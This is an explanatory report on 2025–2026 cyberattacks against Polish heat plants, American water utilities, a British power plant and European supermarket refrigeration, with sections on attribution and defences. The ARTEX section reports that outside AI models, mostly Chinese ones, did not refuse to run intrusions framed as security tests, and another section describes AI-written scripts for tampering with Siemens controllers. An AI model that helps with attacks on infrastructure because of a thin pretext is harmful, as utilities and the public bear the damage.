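The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. On the same morning, its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water stopped. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the company assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage to CERT Polska only for information. The agency knew about the other attacks that day and investigated anyway. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, it took more than three months to find out what had happened.

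The attackers had reached the heat plant from a wind farm. A mobile router at the farm's substation connected it to a private mobile data network. The distribution system operator ran this network to communicate with remote sites, and any device on it could contact any other. From 18 December the attackers searched the network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was connected to the plant's control system. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a route.

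The wind farm did not require a second proof of identity at its firewall, and the heat plant had left a factory password on equipment that it trusted. The operator protected its own systems by requiring a simple serial connection between them and each substation. However, it set no rule for who could log in to the router and did not isolate its customers' devices from each other, which exposed customers to one another through a network meant to keep outsiders away.

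The attackers tried twice to guess the password to the plant's firewall and failed, so they got in through the mobile network instead. After a week of exploring, they stopped the controllers that ran the turbine and the water treatment, and locked them with new passwords. They also disabled ten pieces of network equipment in the same way as at the farms.

Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still inside. They reset the locked controllers to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the programs. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. NIST's advice on backups is meant to make this kind of recovery possible. However, the reset also deleted the controllers' records of the attack, and the attackers erased most of the other evidence. Investigators could reconstruct the attackers' route only because one router ran old software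 that kept its log through a factory reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

CERT Polska mentions no use of AI in this attack. Some of the attackers' actions ran automatically, but an ordinary script can reset ten devices in a row.

### Why separate sites failed together

Companies with no business connection had installed the same firewalls and converters and, in most cases, the same controllers at the Polish farms. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by the industrial security company Dragos, points out that standard configurations let attackers repeat one method at many sites. It adds that small generating sites run on tight budgets, need extensive remote access, and often fall below the size at which security regulations apply.

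Shared equipment explains only part of the damage, though. The attackers disabled controllers from two manufacturers, and both kinds had default passwords. If half the farms had bought from a third manufacturer and kept its default password, they would probably have fared no better. The computers that survived were the same make as those that did not, and differed only in their password. These were common-mode failures mainly because so many owners had kept the default settings.

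Installers may have made the attacks easier by reusing logins across customers. CERT Polska notes that energy companies commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several sites. At the smaller heat plant, the attackers tried to log in to the firewall with a username associated with a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites, apparently expecting the installer to have used the same login there. An owner can choose its equipment carefully and still be vulnerable if its contractor sets up every customer's site in the same way.

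The private mobile network was a more familiar kind of shared supplier, and it connected the wind farm to an otherwise unrelated heat plant. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use such networks and found that the same open configuration is common in Poland. It believes the configuration is also widespread abroad. It recommends that network operators block devices from contacting each other, and that plants trust these networks no more than the internet.

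The grid operator could not have learned from the N-1 test that an attacker might disable 30 farms in a day. For that, it would have needed to know which firewalls the farms used and who had installed them, which grid operators do not ordinarily have to know.

### Who attacked Poland

Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which Russian agency they worked for. CERT Polska found that the hacked servers and routers the attackers had routed their attack through largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had already described. That network belonged to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear. A joint advisory from the United States and 12 other countries, which CyberScoop covered in July 2026, identifies the group with Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies,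 but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

ESET and Dragos pointed to Sandworm, which is part of the rival GRU. ESET compared the wiper from the large heat plant with one that Sandworm had used in Ukraine. Both skip certain folders, treat large and small files differently, and reach computers through the organisation's central directory. ESET has medium confidence in its attribution and lists some evidence against it, mainly that Sandworm had previously hidden its operations in Poland or disguised them as extortion. Dragos has moderate confidence that the attacker was a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska found the same similarities too general to settle whether Sandworm took part.

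The two accounts are partly compatible because they rest on different evidence. CERT Polska bases its attribution on how the attackers got in, and ESET on the program they ran once inside. ESET limits its attribution to the wiper and accepts that another group may have done the preparatory work. In Ukraine in 2025, it saw a different group break into organisations and pass the access to Sandworm.

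Governments have sided with CERT Polska. On 13 July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed Center 16 and announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) endorsed the EU's finding. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* mentions sabotage of more than one combined heat and power plant, but neither it nor the British announcement gives the evidence. The Kremlin denies carrying out such attacks. CERT Polska did not name a culprit in its August analysis of the smaller plant, but a separate group is unlikely because the attackers there got in through one of the same wind farms.

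### The Caracas blackout of 3 January 2026

Five days after the Polish attacks, parts of Caracas lost power while US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It is uncertain whether hackers helped cause the blackout.

US officials hinted at a cyber attack. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command and Space Command had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the operation. A spokesperson for Cyber Command told Axios that the command was "proud to support" the raid (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). In these statements, none of them said that hackers turned off the power. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that it is unclear whether Cyber Command carried out reconnaissance,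 disruption or both.

The explicit claim of a cyber attack comes from the press. One widely cited newspaper report relied on unnamed people briefed on the operation and offered no technical evidence. Zonouz's article for Fortune (2026) went further and said that the blackout resulted from precise manipulation of the grid's control systems, not from bombed towers or severed lines.

However, there is good evidence of physical damage. Venezuela's state electricity company said an attack had severely damaged two substations and put four power lines out of service. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) established the locations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of bullet holes, destroyed equipment and leaking oil, and footage of a third damaged substation inside the Fuerte Tiuna military base. Power-grid and military specialists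 who saw the material told CyberScoop that the damage alone was enough to explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs the security firm Ampyx Cyber, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would also need a cyber attack.

The location of the outage is ambiguous evidence of hacking. An infrastructure expert told Axios that the power went out only where the raid took place, which made an ordinary Venezuelan blackout unlikely. That is a fair point, but shooting at local substations would produce the same pattern. The length of the outage fits physical damage better. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate, told CyberScoop that her team saw power fail in only a few areas, for a couple of hours, but press reports say that some districts near the base were dark for three days. Hackers can also cause long outages by destroying software, as they tried to do in Poland,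 so duration alone does not rule out a cyberattack.

The specialists still think hackers may have helped, perhaps by spending months studying the grid to find its weak points, or by briefly cutting the power to confuse the defenders before the missiles arrived. Mark Montgomery, a retired US rear admiral, called such a combination of hacking and missile strikes plausible and said the Venezuelan grid was an easy target for hackers. CyberScoop found that neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed that a cyber attack caused the outage. There is no public evidence that AI helped cut the power.

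A grid company that mistakes the Caracas attack for a purely digital one might spend its money on firewalls and leave its substations protected only by a wire fence. The small Polish heat plant recovered quickly because its staff could reload the programs that the attackers had stopped. Backup copies can't repair a transformer damaged by gunfire, and a replacement may take months to arrive.

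## Attacks on water and power controllers in 2026

During 2026, hackers broke into industrial controllers at American water utilities, energy companies and town governments, and a suspected Iranian attack shut down a small British power plant. The American attacks were simple because the controllers were open to the internet. The known damage was limited. Some water treatment plants stopped for a time, pressure fell in some pipes, and some sites flooded. In the second half of the year, US agencies also warned that AI was making attacks quicker to prepare and carry out, but the activity they described was mostly reconnaissance and data theft.

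### The spring campaign against Rockwell controllers

Rockwell Automation makes the Allen-Bradley controllers used throughout American industry. On 7 April six US agencies warned that hackers had been disrupting these controllers since at least March. Their warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026), covers victims in local government, water and energy. The hackers found controllers reachable from the internet and connected to them with the manufacturer's own programming software. They copied the controllers' program files and changed the figures on operators' screens.

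Changing what an operator's screen shows is a cruder form of attack than feeding a grid's control room false readings that can mislead it. A grid's software compares its readings with each other, but a town waterworks with one well and one tank may have no way to check a false tank level except sending someone to look.

The agencies did not publish the number of victims. They reported operational disruption and financial loss in "a few cases" but did not mention any broken equipment. In a similar campaign that began in November 2023, hackers compromised at least 75 devices made by another manufacturer, Unitronics, including some at water utilities.

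The attribution is firmer than for any of the later attacks. All six agencies assessed that a group affiliated with Iran was responsible and wanted to cause disruption in the United States. They thought the group had probably stepped up its attacks in response to Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel, which began in February. Some of the preparation may predate the conflict, since the agencies traced seven of the eight internet addresses they published to the group from January 2025 onwards.

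They mainly advised taking controllers off the internet and routing any remote access through a guarded gateway. They also recommended using the physical switch that blocks remote reprogramming on some controllers. Using the switch is free, but someone must then visit the site whenever the program needs an update. On 22 July, four days before the attacks on water systems began, the FBI and its partners widened the warning to controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens, two other large manufacturers.

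### The July attacks on American water systems

The first reports came from Minnesota, where hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, 2026). In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the hackers shut down the controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant. The town temporarily had only the water in its tower and asked residents to use less for a few hours. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, could not communicate with its water equipment until the afternoon of 28 July. Crews there kept the system running, and the attack did not affect water levels or quality.

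Some treatment plants shut down temporarily, but most of the utilities kept operating by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. The figure of 30 also overstates the disruption, because Minnesota's technology agency counted every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not the water supply was affected.

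On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, said that utilities in at least seven states had reported similar incidents. The attackers had changed the network addresses and passwords of Rockwell controllers, so staff could no longer monitor or control them. The agencies said the effects "have included loss of pressure and flooding" (Municipal Sewer & Water, 2026). Low pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly advised residents to boil their water (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University.

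At least one organisation also found that someone had altered the programs in its controllers at several sites, according to The Hacker News (2026). Reports of this are rarer than reports of lockouts, but it could be more dangerous. Staff notice at once when a password stops working, but an altered program may run pumps wrongly for some time, even after staff have regained access and believe the incident is over.

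The attacks had reached 12 states by late August, according to The Telegraph. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a CSIS tally of 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia and two in New Jersey. Nobody has publicly explained why Minnesota had so many. Its utilities may share an installer or set-up, as the Polish wind farms did. Minnesota may also have looked harder for attacks than other states did, in which case the tally undercounts attacks elsewhere.

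The case against Iran is good but unofficial. The FBI did not publicly name a culprit when it announced the attacks. US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks, according to officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told PBS that she would be shocked if it were anyone else. President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota's incompetence. Schneier on Security's *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) counters that six other states were hacked too.

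The technical evidence is consistent with an Iranian attack but does not prove one. The attackers targeted the same manufacturer's controllers as in the spring, and in at least one case they tampered with program files again. But they targeted different models, and although they locked staff out by changing passwords and addresses, this does not point specifically to Iran because the Russian attackers in Poland did it too. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave Congress written testimony about Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian criminals. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that he listed water and energy among the sectors they increasingly focused on. His testimony describes a pattern since February and does not establish who attacked Minnesota.

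### A British power plant offline for four days

On 22 August The Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July, around the time of the American water attacks. The hack is thought to be the first to stop a power plant in Britain, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 attacks on critical infrastructure in the year to June, according to Ynetnews.

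Michael Shanks, the energy minister, said that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" and that officials had briefed the heads of energy companies afterwards, as Zorz reported in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The government has not confirmed the length of the shutdown or the link to Iran, which come from The Telegraph's sources. The authorities have not named the plant.

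A government source told the newspaper that the plant was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". A spokesman said there was never a risk to the wider energy system. Both statements are believable because Britain has dozens of small power stations, and some gas-fired ones run only when the grid needs extra electricity.

The source also said the plant was far below the size at which a generator must by law report cyber activity. The National Cyber Security Centre learned of this attack anyway, but an official who relies on mandatory reports might not hear about attacks on ten such plants, even if together they were large enough to matter. In Poland the attackers reached at least 30 small sites in one day. Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai told Zorz that the next attack could hit several smaller operators at once.

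Nobody has published how the hackers got in, what kind of plant it was or which devices they reached, so outsiders cannot assess the attack much further. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks has medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said four days could be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. Staff did well if they had to rebuild the control system, but if the hackers had only changed a few passwords, four days would suggest that the plant had no usable backups. The hackers' purpose is also unclear, though The Telegraph suggested they might have wanted to show what they could do.

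### What AI changed in the attacks on Siemens controllers

In August the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which describes hackers using AI against controllers. The hackers searched for Siemens controllers that were open to the internet and ran outdated software or had weak protection. They used AI to write scripts that could read and change the data inside a controller, and disguised them as ordinary monitoring software. The sectors they targeted most were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

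The agencies call the saving in expertise and time dramatic. It matters because few hackers know the communication formats that controllers use. Mueller told Axios that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before attacking it. An AI model can write a script from the public documentation and revise the script when a defence blocks it.

The hackers' scripts depended on known flaws, missing or default passwords, and controllers that accepted connections from the internet, so AI did not give them a new way in. The most important defences stay the same, because a script written faster with AI must still reach a controller before it can do anything. The agencies' list begins with finding out which controllers an organisation owns, updating them and taking them off the internet.

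The agencies called the threat active and judged that the hackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later by testing their tools and studying particular sites. They listed safety incidents, damaged equipment and long stoppages as possible results of unauthorised access, but did not report any. They gave no number of victims and blamed no country.

Preparation can quickly lead to harm, however, because an intruder who reads a controller's data learns which number sets the speed of a pump, and a script that can read that number can often change it too. The hackers had already changed some controller data, and the agencies thought these changes might be tests or preparation for an attack. The hackers also targeted the versions of these controllers that run safety functions. A safety system is much less useful if an intruder can reach it by the same route as the ordinary controls.

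The public evidence does not show that AI helped the hackers who stopped the plant in Braham. Axios connected the AI-written scripts with the water attacks because both involved industrial controllers. But the scripts in the NSA's advisory were for Siemens equipment, and when the FBI issued its warning, it had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell equipment.

### Automated attack tools in November and December

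The warnings at the end of the year concern AI that carries out intrusions as well as writing tools for them. The best-known example is ARTEX, which its developer released for free in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests. A user describes a goal in plain language, and a group of AI agents scans the target, looks for weaknesses and exploits them. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to an outside one. Attackers have mostly picked Chinese models, which are cheap and showed no sign of refusing when the user presented the attack as a security test. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

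The FBI's figure of under three hours from first target to privileged access comes from the fastest cases and is not an average, as International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes. Privileged access means an administrator's control over computers and accounts.

For comparison, the intruders at the large Polish heat plant were active by March 2025 and copied its password directory in July. The comparison is rough because they may not have been in a hurry, but it shows how much time a defender could once have had. ARTEX is conspicuous on a network and may set off alarms, but a small utility with nobody watching at night could receive the first alarm and lose control of its accounts before the morning shift.

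An attacker who takes over a utility's office accounts does not necessarily control its pumps. If the utility keeps its office network separate from its controls, the attacker would have to break in a second time, and the FBI's account does not indicate how well ARTEX would manage that. The FBI listed energy companies among the targets but gave no example of an attacker using ARTEX to operate machinery. The campaigns it singled out were thefts of personal data from South Korean financial institutions and the compromise that exposed customers of a cloud backup service.

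On 30 November CISA reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at critical infrastructure organisations and at federal, state and local government bodies. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that the tools increase the speed of attacks and the number of targets, but do not change hackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. CISA did not break the incidents down by sector or report that any of them had interrupted a physical service. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

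The FBI's warning of 5 December was about attacks on "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). US agencies count government as critical infrastructure, so the phrase does not necessarily include power stations or waterworks. The FBI named no victims or culprits.

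Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants basic containment to run automatically because the tools are so fast. Software would cancel stolen logins and isolate infected systems, and staff would review its decisions afterwards. This makes sense for an office network, where a wrong decision locks someone out of their email for an hour. It is riskier for industrial controls because, as Lohn warned, attackers might trick defensive software into cutting off equipment. A utility could automate the response in its office and let a person decide about the plant, if the plant can run on its own in the meantime.

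### Why small operators are easy targets

The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so even a hundred victims would be fewer than one in a thousand. Many of these systems belong to small towns. Stengle and Tucker note that local water plants often lack the money and know-how to install updates and take other precautions. Remote access is attractive to such a utility because one technician can check several pumps without driving to each. The NSA's advisory warns that if an outside contractor has remote access to a controller, the owner may not know that the controller is open to the internet.

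Neither regulation nor funding has closed the security gap at water utilities. The EPA tried during the Biden administration to require basic cyber security measures at the utilities, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. In 2024 its inspector general found vulnerabilities at hundreds of utilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) cites experts who think funding is not keeping pace with the threat. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that specialists want both stronger protections and more money. Rules and funding probably need to come together, because a town of 1,700 people would struggle to comply with a rule it could not afford, and a grant with no conditions might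 go to replacing old pipes.

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that AI removes a protection small operators used to have. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), he says that expert attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scanning, but that AI agents are cheap enough to examine an obscure organisation closely, including its unusual or forgotten systems. He recommends removing every connection and feature that people do not really need. For a small utility, that may mean giving up some remote access and paying for more trips to its sites.

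His argument is sound for organisations with unusual systems, but it does not explain the attacks of 2026. The water utilities had common controllers open to the internet, which older scanning tools could already find. AI may matter more in later attacks on organisations whose equipment is too unfamiliar for most hackers to bother with.

An attack on one small site also does limited harm. Braham's water plant serves only Braham, and its failure could not spread through the pipes to the next town, whereas a fault can spread across an electricity grid. The town had a full water tower to draw on while staff diagnosed the problem, and crews elsewhere could run the equipment by hand. The British plant supplied so little electricity that other stations easily replaced it. To do serious harm, an attacker would have to hit many such sites at the same time.

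The July attackers reached more than 30 systems in two days, so attackers can clearly hit many sites. In an NPR report carried by OPB, Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, said that the July attacks looked like "a shot across the bow". Doing much more harm would require keeping systems out of service for longer. That is harder for attackers, but utilities also have little in reserve. A small utility has few people who can run its plant by hand, and neighbouring towns that hire the same contractor would have to wait their turn for repairs. A water tower can supply a town for some hours, while CISA's guidance in May asked operators to plan for weeks to months of isolation.

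## Attacks on logistics: supermarket refrigeration and Blue Yonder

In a single night in October 2026, hackers remotely warmed the fridges and freezers of about 700 French food businesses, most of them supermarkets. Three weeks later, similar attacks hit more than 100 sites across Europe. Shops have to throw away meat that has thawed, so a few hours without control were enough to cause lasting losses. The food trade also depends on planning and warehouse software. In November 2024, an attack on one supplier of this software, Blue Yonder, disrupted retailers on both sides of the Atlantic.

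### How hackers heated freezers in France

Commercial freezers defrost themselves by briefly warming their cooling coils to melt the ice that builds up on them. A controller in the store starts these cycles, monitors the temperature sensors and raises alerts. Retailers connect the controllers to the internet so that contractors can find and fix faults remotely.

On the night of 11 October, hackers took over these controllers and started defrost cycles lasting eight hours instead of one, which also delayed the alerts, according to Exame's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre o ataque hacker a freezers* (2026). Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* reports that the hackers also disabled automated alerts. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Some units caught fire, and the French government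 counted at least 15 fires in its report, according to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026).

The fridges lacked the same safeguards as the Polish wind farms. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French fridges were "connected directly to the internet with default passwords", as quoted in The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*. Danfoss, the Danish company that made many of the controllers, said most of them were old models that no longer received security updates.

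France's finance minister told parliament that the hackers had hit about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. The later government report also counts 700 sites, but includes butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories, so the share of supermarkets hit was probably a little below 7%. According to the report, the same hackers targeted Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants at the same time, causing moderate disruption.

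Estimates of the losses vary widely. The Los Angeles Times reports that Intermarché, the chain with the most stores affected, lost "tens of millions of euros" in a day. Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* gives the estimate of Intermarché's parent group as several million. The lower figure fits the accounts of individual stores better. One Intermarché owner said his lost food had cost him €21,000, according to Exame. Another, in Normandy, threw out €3,000 worth, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Even at €21,000 each, 300 stores would lose only €6.3 million in food. Repairs and lost sales would add to this, so tens of millions is more plausible as a total for the whole country.

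The Normandy store had its equipment running again the same day, but its manager expected to need nearly a week to replace the stock.

### The second wave in November

The second wave began at about 2 a.m. on Monday 2 November. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* lists eight affected countries: Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. A week later Martin put the number at at least 11, including Britain and France.

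The table gives the number of stores affected in each chain. The October figures come from Exame, Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* and The Straits Times' *Hackers hit French supermarkets in attack disabling fridges*. Most of the November figures come from TechCentral.ie, Boston 25 News' *Supermarket freezers in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *European grocery chains' freezers, refrigerators targeted in apparent cyberattacks*. The figure for the size of the Swedish chain ICA comes from IBTimes UK's *Hackers Remotely Set Swedish Supermarket Freezers to 50C in Devastating Overnight Cyberattack*.

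| Wave | Chain | Stores affected |
|---|---|---|
| October | Intermarché and Netto (France) | at least 300 |
| October | Coopérative U (France) | between 80 and just over 100, of about 2,000 |
| October | Carrefour (France) | 80 of about 6,000 |
| October | Monoprix (France) | about 30 |
| November | Delhaize (Belgium and Luxembourg) | several dozen |
| November | ICA (Sweden) | 23 of about 1,300 |
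| November | Carrefour (Belgium) | 15 of about 700 |
| November | SuperValu (Ireland) | 13 |
| November | Coop (Sweden) | 7 of about 800 |
| November | Spar stores supplied by Colruyt (Belgium) | 5 |
| November | Kesko (Finland) | "a handful" of 1,100 |

The damage in November was smaller and depended largely on how soon somebody noticed. In Estonia, a refrigeration company dealt with an attack on one store within minutes, and the store suffered no significant damage. At an ICA store in Stockholm, staff discovered the attack hours later and the store lost everything in its freezers, according to The Korea Times' *New cyberattack on supermarket fridges sweeps across Europe* (2026). A Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 of meat although his fridges reached only 18°C. Xinhua's *British food supply chain businesses affected by cyberattack* (2026) reports that three British meat suppliers lost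 nothing because their units were empty.

The most worrying targets were three sites of the French national blood service. The attack went through a supplier of refrigeration equipment, and monitoring alarms alerted staff in time, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*. Staff moved some of the blood to other cold stores and lost none of it.

Retailers had three weeks' warning, but some repairs took longer. Coop in Sweden had planned an upgrade because of the French attack, but hackers attacked before the upgrade happened. Sabcobel, which runs Delhaize's refrigeration, had been working on protection since October, but its chief executive said the units needed physical modifications.

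Governments mostly told owners to take controllers off the internet. The French cyber security agency, ANSSI, published an alert on 12 October and kept updating it. British officials worked through the night of 2 November contacting organisations with exposed equipment. The next day, Ireland's agency issued an advisory telling owners to check temperature settings, defrost schedules and alarms for changes they had not made, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. Five US agencies followed on 5 November.

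### Who did it, and whether AI helped

On 9 November France blamed Iran for the October attack and named Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards also known as CyberAv3ngers. The United States had linked the unit to the 2023 attacks on Unitronics controllers at water utilities. Investigators found traces of Farsi and matched the intrusion pattern and servers to the unit's earlier operations, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. France summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions, and Paris prosecutors requested arrest warrants for three men. Iran denies involvement.

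The French attribution is stronger than the American one for the July water attacks, because a government has made it formally, published a report and described the kinds of evidence behind it. But it covers only the October attacks. Later in November, nobody had attributed the second wave, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. Sabcobel's chief executive thinks those attackers used the October method, but this is weak evidence of who they were, because news reports had already outlined the method and others could have copied it. The security company Lupovis set up imitation Danfoss controllers as traps and recorded 256 attempted attacks on them from 91 sources between 20 and 30 October. UA.News' *Cyberattacks hit meat processing companies in Britain* reports that some of these came from servers Lupovis had previously linked to Russian operations, but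 Lupovis could not identify a group.

Experts saw no sign of AI in the attacks. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the British agency, said "this wasn't an AI attack" and pointed to weaknesses that had long been public. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said there was no evidence of AI and that the techniques did not require it. A spokesperson for Belgium's cyber security centre was more concerned about AI, but she was talking about the general rise in incidents. The attackers may still have used AI, for example to write a script, but as with the water utilities, default passwords made it unnecessary.

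### The controllers that unrelated shops had in common

The rival supermarkets Intermarché and Carrefour have little to do with a butcher or a blood bank, but the refrigeration of all four was vulnerable at the same time because a few makers supply the controllers. ANSSI identified hacked equipment from Danfoss and from the American company Copeland, including its Dixell brand. Food & Drink Business calls the main Danfoss and Copeland models two of the most widely deployed in commercial refrigeration. Besides this technical uniformity, some of the victims shared a supplier. Intermarché's parent group said the attack had affected a service provider that manages its refrigeration.

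The makers had known about flaws in some of these products. The security company Claroty found that an attacker could manipulate the cooling while the system still reported normal temperatures. Danfoss released a fix in August 2025, according to Cooling Post, more than a year before the French attack. Forescout, another security company, observed systems of this Danfoss model and found that 80% were running outdated software with known flaws. Many of the hacked controllers were too old to receive a fix. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told ITPro, in *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*, that refrigeration equipment often stays in service long after its software support ends.

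Forescout also counted 12,976 exposed refrigeration services in 99 countries, particularly Italy and Greece. It counted observations of services on the internet, so one site may appear more than once, and an exposed service may have a strong password. Some reports therefore overstated the finding when they described nearly 13,000 vulnerable systems. Censys, an internet-scanning company, looked for only one Danfoss product and found about 1,000.

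In North America, Copeland has the larger presence. Its vice president of software, Josh Weaver, said in 2025 that about two-thirds of grocery stores there used its products, as Jacobs reported in *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*. He was responding to the discovery of ten flaws in two of its controllers, and he stressed that not all of those stores were affected. One flaw was a maintenance password that anyone who knew the pattern could work out. Weaver said customers had asked for repeatable passwords, which Copeland has since removed.

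Britain largely avoided the October attack because its retailers mostly use controllers from another maker, Resource Data Management (RDM). This was partly luck, because in late October a researcher found a serious flaw in RDM's equipment too. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* describes how retailers, government agencies and security firms took thousands of controllers offline before anyone was known to have exploited the flaw. RDM disputes the comparison with the French attacks and says that a hacker would first have needed a piece of its hardware. Buying from different makers limits how far one attack can spread, but it also gives owners more products to keep secure.

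### Did central management protect the other ICA stores?

ICA's account suggests that who owned the equipment mattered as much as its brand. The chain said all 23 affected stores had connected their refrigeration outside its centrally managed store network. Other chains reported something similar. Kesko's affected stores were smaller ones outside its central security network, and the five Spar shops belonged to independent owners with their own refrigeration systems.

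The strength of this evidence depends on how many stores were outside ICA's network. If the hackers struck stores at random and half of all stores were outside the network, the chance that all 23 victims would be outside it is about one in eight million. If nine out of ten stores were outside, the chance would be about 9%, and the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Stores outside the network may also have had older equipment, which would have put them at risk under any management. ICA also has an interest in showing that its own network was safe.

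An earlier episode makes ICA's account more believable. In 2019 the Swedish magazine Techworld found 36 grocery stores and a slaughterhouse whose RDM cooling controls were open to the internet. Local ICA owners had bought and installed their systems themselves, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Frysdiskar på Ica oskyddade på nätet*. ICA said such systems were formally the owner's responsibility, and it phoned owners with security advice. Seven years later, some ICA stores still had their refrigeration outside the central network.

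Sabcobel ran Delhaize's refrigeration, and hackers still reached several dozen stores, so having one company in charge was evidently not enough. ICA's central network may have helped mainly because outsiders could not reach it, and an independent owner could get the same protection by disconnecting the controller from the internet. Central management makes it easier to protect every store this way, but one mistake can also affect every store.

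### Limits that refuse a dangerous setting

Patrick Lamplmair, co-founder of the security company Tributech, told ITPro that a freezer should reject any command to heat itself to 50°C, whoever sends it. He proposes that equipment check each new setting against physical limits before acting on it. These limits would reduce the harm an intruder could do after getting past passwords and network barriers. They would also stop bad commands from a careless technician, or from an AI system that a retailer had installed to save energy.

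The limit has to be somewhere the intruder cannot change it. If it is only a setting in the store's main controller, whoever takes over that controller can remove it. In their November advisory, the US agencies recommended setting limits on the devices downstream of the controller, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026). One such device could be the small unit in each cabinet that switches the heater on.

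Suppose this unit accepts only freezer target temperatures between −25°C and −15°C. It would reject a command to heat to 50°C, but this limit alone would not have stopped the French attack, because defrosting is a normal function that works by heating. The unit would also need to end any defrost after, say, 45 minutes and refuse to start another too soon. A heat-sensitive fuse that cuts power to the heater would add protection against fire without needing software.

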